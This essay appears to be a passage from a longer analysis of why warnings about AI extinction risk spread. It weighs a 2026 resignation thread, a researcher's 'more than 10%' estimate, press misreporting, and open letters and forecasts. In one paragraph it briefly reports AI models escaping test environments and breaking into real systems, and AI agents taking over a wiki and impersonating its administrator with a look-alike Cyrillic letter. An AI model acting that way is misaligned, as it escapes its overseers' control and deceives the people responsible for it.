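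CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes most of the thread, and none of the quotations contains a probability. The quotations in the Associated Press report, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), don't contain one either. On this evidence, Coxon's warning was an unquantified statement like the two from 2023, except that it included a deadline. He described what his colleagues believed and offered no estimate of his own.

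Evan Hubinger then gave a probability. He leads alignment science at Anthropic, the research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct that AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed his reply beside one from Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company. Marks gave no odds, but wrote that AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in the next few years and that senior employees were generally the most concerned.

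### The three hours before the number

Hubinger replied within about three hours. If he had waited a few days, view counts from before and after his reply might have shown how much difference it made.

*What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026) includes a copy of Coxon's first post, timed at 12:04 am on 9 September. That must be GMT, since it was still 8 September in America. Three hours later, by 11:06 pm Eastern time, the journalist Christiaan Triebert was sharing Hubinger's reply on Bluesky, in a message reproduced in *Anthropic Researcher says More Than 10% Chance AI 'could Kill All Humans'* (lamplighter, 2026). Yashar Ali (2026) told his Substack followers about the 10% figure at 4:24 am GMT.

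Nobody seems to have recorded how many views Coxon had before the reply. The earliest precise count, in Hopkins's *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026), came more than 16 hours after the reply. Axios' *Scoop*, Fortune (2026), Geudens, and the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) give later counts.

| Date and time (GMT) | Time since the first post | Views of the first post | Source |
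|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September, 19:45 | 20 hours | 104 million | Hopkins |
| 9 September, 23:14 | 23 hours | Over 115 million | Axios |
| 10 September | Less than 2 days | Over 150 million | Fortune |
| 12 September, 13:32 | 3.5 days | 167 million | Geudens |
| 13 September | More than 4 days | 169 million | paddo |

If the first 104 million views had arrived at a steady rate, about 16 million would have come before Hubinger's reply. But posts often gain views slowly at first and faster as people share them, so the number could be far smaller. Hourly view counts for both posts would make the estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show how many people shared Coxon's post because of Hubinger's reply.

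The thread had a planned launch. According to paddo, The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that cover AI policy reposted it with comments within 15 minutes. The warning was therefore already reaching journalists and people who follow AI before Hubinger put a number on it. We can't tell from these times how far it would have spread without him.

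The 169 million views are also for the first post alone, which doesn't mention extinction or its probability. Many people who saw it may never have read the rest of the thread or Hubinger's reply. X can count the same user more than once, so the view count can't support Huamani's statement that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight.

### A figure for the headline

Hubinger's number had a more visible effect on the press. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) put it in the headline and left out the resignation. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* mentioned both, with the number first. A BBC report, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) relayed, also opened with the number.

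Other editors didn't use the number. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) and Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* took their headlines from Coxon's own words. Huamani's report came out on the afternoon of 9 September and mentions neither Hubinger nor his estimate. Axios based a headline partly on Hubinger's reply but left out the number. The number probably helped some outlets write a second story about the resignation, but they could have written one without it, about a senior researcher agreeing that his employer's technology might kill everyone.

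Reporters changed the estimate when they repeated it, as others had with the survey figure in 2023. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) changed "more than 10%" to 10%. Its summary also added the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in the sentence where Hubinger gave his estimate. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) seems to have combined details about Hubinger and Coxon. Coxon had worked on pretraining rather than safety, and his deadline was the end of the decade. The year 2036 comes from adding Hubinger's ten years to 2026.

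### Why this resignation and not the earlier ones

Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared Coxon's post with two of these earlier warnings. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and got roughly 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon's post got over 150 million views in less than 48 hours and eventually reached 169 million, about 28 times Leike's total.

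Neither the lines that Lichtenberg quotes from Leike and Sharma nor Coxon's first post contains a probability. The difference in reach must therefore come from something other than a probability in the first post, possibly the number in Hubinger's reply.

Axios judged that the warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger publicly backed it. This is the best support for the idea that his reply mattered, but Axios credited his backing and mentioned the odds only after quoting his belief that AI could kill everyone. The blogger paddo also thought the story spread because insiders confirmed it, since the companies had met earlier resignations with silence. Of the four insiders paddo named, only Hubinger gave a number. The others were Marks; Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, who found Coxon's account "broadly accurate"; and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called for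 "extreme caution".

Hubinger's 10% estimate was not especially new, since Geoffrey Hinton had been giving similar odds for years. But Hinton had left Google before he spoke freely about the danger, whereas Hubinger was still working on it at Anthropic. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* argued that this difference made the estimate news, whether or not it was correct. If so, the same estimate from an outsider would have attracted much less attention.

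The Next Web also stressed Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan. Readers of LessWrong might have been less surprised, because he had posted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* there (evhub, 2025). Most people who saw his reply on X had presumably not read that essay. For them, "we do not yet have a plan" may have been at least as alarming as the probability, which he gave in the same short message.

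The timing was also favourable, because Coxon's readers had recent, concrete examples of AI escaping human control, which Leike's and Sharma's readers did not. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced within about a week of each other that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into real computer systems. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) describes another incident, which became public only days before Coxon resigned. AI agents from OpenAI had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. They also created an account that copied the administrator's name but replaced a Latin "e" with a Cyrillic letter.

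Industry leaders were already voicing concern before Coxon's thread. Two days earlier, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Pachocki as saying that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd". But the incidents and the executives' concern can't fully explain why the warnings spread. In July, after two OpenAI models escaped, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter about slowing development, and Lichtenberg found that it had not produced as strong a political response.

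Lichtenberg put more weight on hostility to data centres. American opinion had turned against them in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Gallup and The Economist/YouGov each found that at least 71% opposed having one nearby. People who already resent AI companies may be more willing to share an accusation against them, but Lichtenberg gives no evidence that the people who spread Coxon's thread objected to data centres.

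His other explanation hardly depends on the content of the warning. In an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it, so others hear it more often too. In a related process called an information cascade, people set aside their own judgement because so many others appear to agree. Something as trivial as the timing of an algorithm, or which accounts share a post first, can start either kind of cascade. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma.

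This explanation is hard to test because a cascade is easy to find after a post has gone viral but hard to predict. It is still a good reason not to attribute the whole difference between 1 million and 169 million views to the wording or to a number, since two nearly identical posts could end up that far apart partly by luck.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom paddo quotes, suggested a "preference cascade" instead, in which people start saying publicly what they already thought because others have done so. That fits Anthropic's staff better. Hubinger had thanked both Marks and Benton for discussions and comments on his 2025 essay, so neither was new to the subject when Coxon resigned. But a preference cascade would not explain why millions of people outside the company paid attention.

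### An alarm, an advertisement or a threat

Many people heard "10%" as if an engineer had said it. Axios explained that people in AI labs can use the figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Yuval Noah Harari and his co-authors had made the same comparison in 2023. It depends on the number, because passengers already accept some risk when they fly. It is also a little misleading, because Hubinger had only his judgement, without the crash records and test results that aircraft engineers have.

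Others saw the warnings as advertising. Anthropic was weeks away from a public share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and critics said AI companies were exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations. Coxon had tried to head off this criticism by writing in his thread that "this is not a marketing stunt". He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. His departure did not address suspicions about Hubinger, who had supplied the probability and still worked at Anthropic.

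Alexander (2026) replied to the critics a month later in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He pointed out that the heads of AI companies had given the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He also cited the 2024 AI Impacts survey, whose results had finally come out. Of its 1,580 respondents, mostly academics with no company affiliation, over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. If these respondents are typical, Hubinger's estimate was ordinary for an AI researcher and can be explained without a share sale.

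The number didn't satisfy people who wanted precision. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, wrote risk as a product:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Here, hazard is the probability of a dangerous event, exposure is the value of what the event could destroy, and vulnerability is how badly the event would affect what is exposed. Benthall complained that the only hazard anyone had named was "AI", and asked what outcomes could be "similarly bad" to extinction. Hubinger gave a percentage but defined the hazard no better. Axios called the insiders' warnings "vague" and "impossible to validate or appraise", even though one of them included a probability.

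Cal Newport, a computer scientist, took the replies as a threat. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he wrote that they had shocked him more than the resignation. He quoted Hubinger's message, which gave odds, and Marks's, which gave none. He objected to both because, in his view, employees of an American company were claiming to build something like a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping.

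Newport doesn't believe that AI agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, so he presumably rejects the 10% estimate. He was still angry, and thought the companies should stop giving hacking tools to agents that run unsupervised for days. He welcomed Gary Marcus's call for a boycott and suggested that Congress might act next. A warning can apparently lead even people who don't accept its estimate to put more pressure on AI companies. The warning had no such effect on Hamiel, who called the claim of approaching extinction "absolutely preposterous" in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026).

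### Politicians and polls

Politicians reacted within about two days. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. Lichtenberg reported that in Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Fortune (2026) also reported that Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, asked countries that week for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, though not necessarily because of Coxon.

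There is little sign that the 10% figure itself moved any of them. Coxon's resignation struck Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, who told Common Dreams that most "tech geeks" don't resign because their technology could end humanity. The report that senators of both parties were drafting safety legislation also credited the resignation.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In an essay published the day before, Amodei had supported pacing AI development but wrote that this did not mean halting the training of models. Coxon had said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. paddo concluded that Amodei had accepted Coxon's view of the problem but proposed the opposite response.

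No pollster seems to have asked the public about extinction from AI both just before and just after the episode. The surveys that Lichtenberg cites are about data centres. The closest baseline is The Argument's poll from May and June, in which 27% of American voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Repeating that question in mid-September would have shown whether opinion had changed since then, but not whether Coxon's warning or Hubinger's number had caused the change.

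## How have other warnings fared with and without numbers?

People still discuss the pause letter and the extinction statement because both succeeded. Two successes can't show how often warnings without a probability spread, or whether warnings with one do better. Answering those questions requires comparing the two with warnings that gave figures and with some that hardly anyone noticed.

Four more open letters gave no odds. The Future of Life Institute organised three of them: a letter on research priorities in January 2015, a letter with The Elders (a group of former world leaders) in February 2024, and the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Employees of AI companies signed the fourth, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Warnings with figures include the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, and AI 2027, a scenario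 from April 2025 whose main figures are dates.

The table sorts these warnings, and some from earlier, by whether they put a figure on the danger and how far they spread. A warning is in the "wide" column if it reached a mass audience or major news outlets, and people well outside its authors' circle then signed it, repeated it or acted on it.

| | Wide uptake | Narrow uptake |
|---|---|---|
| No figure for the danger | Pause letter; extinction statement; 2015 letter; Statement on Superintelligence; *Pacing the Frontier* | 2024 letter with The Elders |
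| A figure for the danger | "Half of AI researchers"; Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%"; *The Precipice*; AI 2027 | Forecasting tournament; Joseph Carlsmith's report |

Some of these placements are debatable. AI 2027 belongs in the bottom row only if a date counts as a figure for the danger, and in that case Jacob Coxon's thread, which gives a deadline, belongs there too. *The Precipice* reached several kinds of reader but never had as large an audience as a viral post. Nobody seems to have polled the public before and after any of the seven new cases, so their effect on public concern is unknown.

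### Letters without odds

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is the mildest of these warnings. It recommends more research, suggests that AI might help eradicate disease and poverty, and refers to the danger only as "potential pitfalls". Max Tegmark circulated the letter to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and researchers who thought the press was treating their field unfairly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun, now a prominent sceptic, both signed it. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, counted more than 70 signers on 11 January. The total has since reached 11,251. The BBC, CNBC and The Telegraph covered the letter, according to Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015).

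Within two weeks of the letter, Elon Musk decided to give the Institute $10 million for research (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). The first grants went to 37 teams. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," Musk said in the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, adding that he agreed with them. Few of the other letters are linked so directly to an action by the words of the person who took it. But Musk had signed the letter himself, so he hardly needed it to persuade him. The forum post *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants* gave part of the credit to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

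The 2024 letter used much stronger language and spread much less. The Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* begins "Our world is in grave danger" and covers climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. It gives no number for AI's risks, and the signers wrote that they "do not yet know how significant" those risks will be. *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity* (Duncan, 2024) reports that more than 130 politicians, celebrities and business people signed, including the former British prime minister Gordon Brown. Ban Ki-moon, the former UN secretary-general, recalled in The Elders' newsletter that the group published the letter on the eve of the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of leaders and defence officials. The letter was available in seven languages and has 2,672 signatures.

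That count doesn't prove the letter failed, because the Elders wanted to reach world leaders, who could read it without signing. But no head of government seems to have read it aloud, as Ursula von der Leyen did with the extinction statement.

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It had more than 700 signers at its launch on 22 October 2025, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and more than 15,000 by that evening. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon put the total at over 50,000, and a 2026 copy of the Future of Life Institute's page shows 134,015. The institute listed coverage by the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, The Guardian and others.

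The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) contains several percentages, but all of them come from an opinion poll. In the poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark inferred from the 5% that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", although the other 95% could include people who were unsure. The closest the release comes to estimating the risk is a quotation from Stuart Russell, who said that AI's developers see "a significant chance" of human extinction.

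No ban had followed by July 2026. That month, the signed statement *Pacing the Frontier* said that the world still lacked the tools even to slow AI development deliberately.

### What *Pacing the Frontier* left out

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Its signers warn of "a real risk" that AI progress will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, but they don't mention extinction or give a probability. The statement had 1,134 signers at its launch on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 a few days later.

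These numbers are small beside 134,015, but only employees of AI companies could sign. On the first day, the signers made up about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and almost 10% of Anthropic's. They included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. Sam Altman told reporters he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

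The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the letter's wording was close to ideal. He listed three choices that had helped people sign: the organisers asked for preparation rather than immediate action, wrote "pace" instead of "pause" or "stop", and did not spell out the full threat. People could therefore sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks". He believed the organisers could not have been more explicit without losing signers.

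Nate Soares, whose comments Mowshowitz printed, thought the letter was too soft. It begins by saying that AI could do great good, but that "that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares read this as a polite way of saying that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2–20% or more than 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. He suggested replacing a later sentence with a blunter one, also without a probability, saying that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred that version, but thought many people would not have signed it because of the word "stop".

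His explanation is plausible, but he was judging from the outside. Nobody seems to have published a draft with a probability in it or a list of people who refused to sign one. Company interests may also have shaped the text, since Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. Even this cautious letter, which gave no number, left some signers too uncomfortable to give their names. Of the 1,134 signers at launch, 267 (almost a quarter) were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*.

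The letter contained no number, but it was still misreported. ABC13 Houston's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a reprinted CNN story, opened by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, was more accurate and called the language "notably careful and slightly vague". The policy analyst Peter Wildeford told her that many of the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause".

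### One in six, 3% and 2027

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. That figure covers every danger he considered, including pandemics and nuclear war. He put the risk from AI, the largest part of the total, at about one in ten, but someone who hears only "one in six" in a discussion of AI could mistake it for his estimate of AI risk.

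Reviewers still use the figure to introduce the book. *Book Reviews* (2025) compares the figure to "a revolver with a single bullet", then calls the book serious and important "whether or not you accept that number". Ord also presented the book at a seminar held by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation (Lacey, *Risky Business*). The careers charity 80,000 Hours interviewed him for more than three hours in the week of publication, but set aside only about ten minutes of the episode (*#72*) for AI.

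Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations in September 2021. He used Ord's comparison of humanity to an adolescent just old enough to get into serious trouble, but left out the book's odds. Ord himself sometimes omits figures. In *The Precipice Revisited*, which reviews the changes since the book was published, he concluded that "nuclear risk is up" without saying by how much.

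The Forecasting Research Institute published the results of its tournament in the summer of 2023, within weeks of the extinction statement. The tournament's estimates, such as the experts' median of 3%, came with a defined event and a deadline, which the statement lacked. The Economist covered the tournament, but the results mostly circulated among people who already argued about forecasts. Critics of p(doom), such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also used the results. But the Institute wasn't campaigning for anything, so the tournament is a weak test of whether a number helps a warning.

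AI 2027 describes, month by month, how AI companies might automate their own research and lose control of the result. The AI Futures Project reports in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks and 166,000 watched one interview about it. These are the authors' own counts, and some visitors may have read little of it. But the authors also appeared on The New York Times' technology podcast and the conservative commentator Glenn Beck's show, and they spoke at Harvard and OpenAI. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes US Vice President JD Vance telling the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it.

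The date in the title of AI 2027 was easy to repeat and misunderstand. Introducing his interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, Ross Douthat told listeners that "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single scenario, but their median date was later because many things could cause delays. Their examples were a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so a delay is likely even though each cause alone is unlikely.

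According to the SE Gyges response, many readers took AI 2027 as a cautionary tale about losing to China, which was not the intended warning. AI 2027 predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll.

### What the four cells can prove

A single warning that spread without numbers is enough to refute the claim that warnings need them. The table has five, though none is a perfect counterexample. Readers of the four letters from 2023 onward could have seen odds elsewhere. The 2015 letter largely avoids that problem because it appeared seven years before the survey behind "half of AI researchers", but it hardly counts as a warning. Defending the claim would require showing that background figures made all four later letters spread, and also excluding the 2015 letter as too mild.

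The exceptions are stronger evidence about some kinds of uptake than about others. All five letters got signatures and press coverage. Only the 2015 letter's request was met quickly, and it was for research, which a single rich donor could pay for. None of the five disproves the claim that governments need a probability before they accept expensive limits on AI.

The 2024 letter shows that leaving out a number is not enough to make a warning spread, and the tournament and Carlsmith's report show that including one is not enough either. The widely repeated figures show that a probability doesn't stop a warning from spreading, but it could still do harm by reducing the audience.

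None of these cases shows what a number would have changed. For any one warning, the effect is

effect of the number = uptake with it − uptake without it

and only one of the two ever happens. The 2024 letter has 2,672 signatures without odds for AI. Nobody can look up how many it would have had with "a one in ten chance" in its second paragraph.

Comparing different warnings is a poor substitute for testing the same warning with and without a probability. Suppose that an unknown author's warning normally gets 1,000 signatures, that famous backers multiply the total by 50, and that including a probability raises it by 20%. A famous group's warning without a probability would get 50,000 signatures, while an unknown author's warning with one would get 1,200. Someone who compared the two would conclude that the probability had cut the total by almost 98%, when it had added 200 signatures.

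The number of cases in each cell means little, because thousands of petitions and reports have presumably disappeared without anyone writing about them, and most would belong in the "narrow" column. Five of the six warnings without a figure had wide uptake, but the share among all such warnings is probably lower.

### What else differed

The Future of Life Institute's four letters allow a slightly better comparison, because the same organisation ran them all and none gives a probability of catastrophe.

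| Letter | Form | Request | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, research priorities | Four paragraphs | More research on making AI beneficial | 11,251 |
| 2023, pause letter | Several paragraphs | Six-month halt to training the most powerful systems | 31,810 |
| 2024, with The Elders | A dozen paragraphs and a list | Long-term thinking about four global threats | 2,672 |
| 2025, superintelligence | One sentence | Ban until it is safe and the public agrees | 134,015 |

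The most popular letter has about 50 times as many signatures as the least popular. That gap did not come from only one of them giving a probability. If other factors can change the total that much, this kind of comparison would not reveal a 10% or 20% effect from including a number.

Growth in the Institute's reach explains little of the fiftyfold difference. Its newsletter had more than 40,000 subscribers according to an older copy of its website, and more than 70,000 according to a 2026 copy.

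Famous names alone don't explain it either, since the 2024 letter had plenty. Their variety may have mattered more than their number. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, chaired The Elders when they published the letter, and she also signed the 2025 statement. But the 2025 signers included Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and evangelical leaders, who could each bring in followers who had never heard of The Elders.

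Length fits the pattern only loosely. The one-sentence statement did best, but the pause letter is far longer and still got 12 times as many signatures as the 2024 letter.

The pause letter also had better timing than most, because it came about a week after its intended readers had first seen GPT-4. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. The Elders chose the date of a conference, which probably meant little to people who weren't attending. Ord recalled that Covid reached Britain and America in full force just as *The Precipice* came out in March 2020. He thought the pandemic had made sweeping catastrophes much easier to believe in, but it must also have left little room in the news for his book.

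The request had the clearest effect, although it changed who signed more than how many did. The most drastic request in the table got the most signatures, but leaders of AI companies tended to sign less demanding statements. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out that no AI company leader except Musk supported the pause letter, while the heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement, which asked for no restrictions. Amodei later signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked only for tools. An organiser who wants company heads to sign would probably find the request a bigger obstacle than a probability, at least with someone like Amodei, who has publicly given his own odds.

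A letter's target matters too. One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they pressure the employees' own managers, as OpenAI's staff pressured the board to bring back Altman. The reader expected a letter aimed at US government policy to achieve much less. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, disagreed and called such letters very useful. That reader wrote that officials know they can't judge the technology themselves, and that a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

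### Petitions and reports

In the first table, all the warnings without a number are open letters, and none of the others are. Comparing the two groups therefore partly means comparing open letters with other kinds of writing, which spread in different ways.

A petition's organiser needs signatories to agree to the text. Suppose 600 people would sign a draft without a number. If a third of them refuse to sign once an estimate is added, as people with higher or lower estimates might under the threshold model, the list shrinks to 400. The 200 who drop out may include the people whose signatures would have made the news. Some people will sign a text they mostly disagree with, as Moshe Vardi did with the pause letter, but an organiser can't rely on that.

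Ord didn't need anyone's consent to print "one in six". Readers who reject the figure have still read the book, and some of them will write about why he is wrong. Disagreement reduces the number of people who sign a petition, but it can increase a report's audience. The AI Futures Project encouraged disagreement by inviting critics to bet against AI 2027. Diego Basch bet $100 that AI systems would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" stage by the end of 2028. It would be much harder to bet against the extinction statement's phrase "a global priority". Another critic of AI 2027 wrote a rival scenario in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay everything into the next decade. The project publicised both the bet and the rival scenario.

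A report can also include several estimates without choosing between them. When *Pacing the Frontier* came out, Kokotajlo publicly revised his probabilities for how the world would handle advanced AI, and Mowshowitz reprinted his notes. Kokotajlo called the numbers guesses and said his co-authors had published somewhat different ones in the same supplement. The Forecasting Research Institute presented the disagreement between experts and superforecasters as one of its main results. Signers of a petition all sign the same text, so they can't each attach a different figure.

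They could, however, endorse a sentence about the disagreement itself, such as one based on Soares's complaint: experts' estimates of the chance that AI destroys civilization run from 2% to more than 90%. Someone at 5% and someone at 95% could both sign that, because it doesn't commit the signer to any estimate. It would be much more informative than "not guaranteed". The organiser might still lose people who think the experts are all guessing, and companies might not want their staff to sign a sentence that mentions 90%.

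An organiser could test how many signatures a warning loses by including a number. Before publishing anything, they could run a split-sample experiment on the invited people, with an estimate in one draft and none in the other. They would then have to tell everyone about the two versions and ask again before adding their names to the published one. The experiment would also have to be private, because if anyone shared both drafts online, public attention would probably shift from the warning to the experiment.
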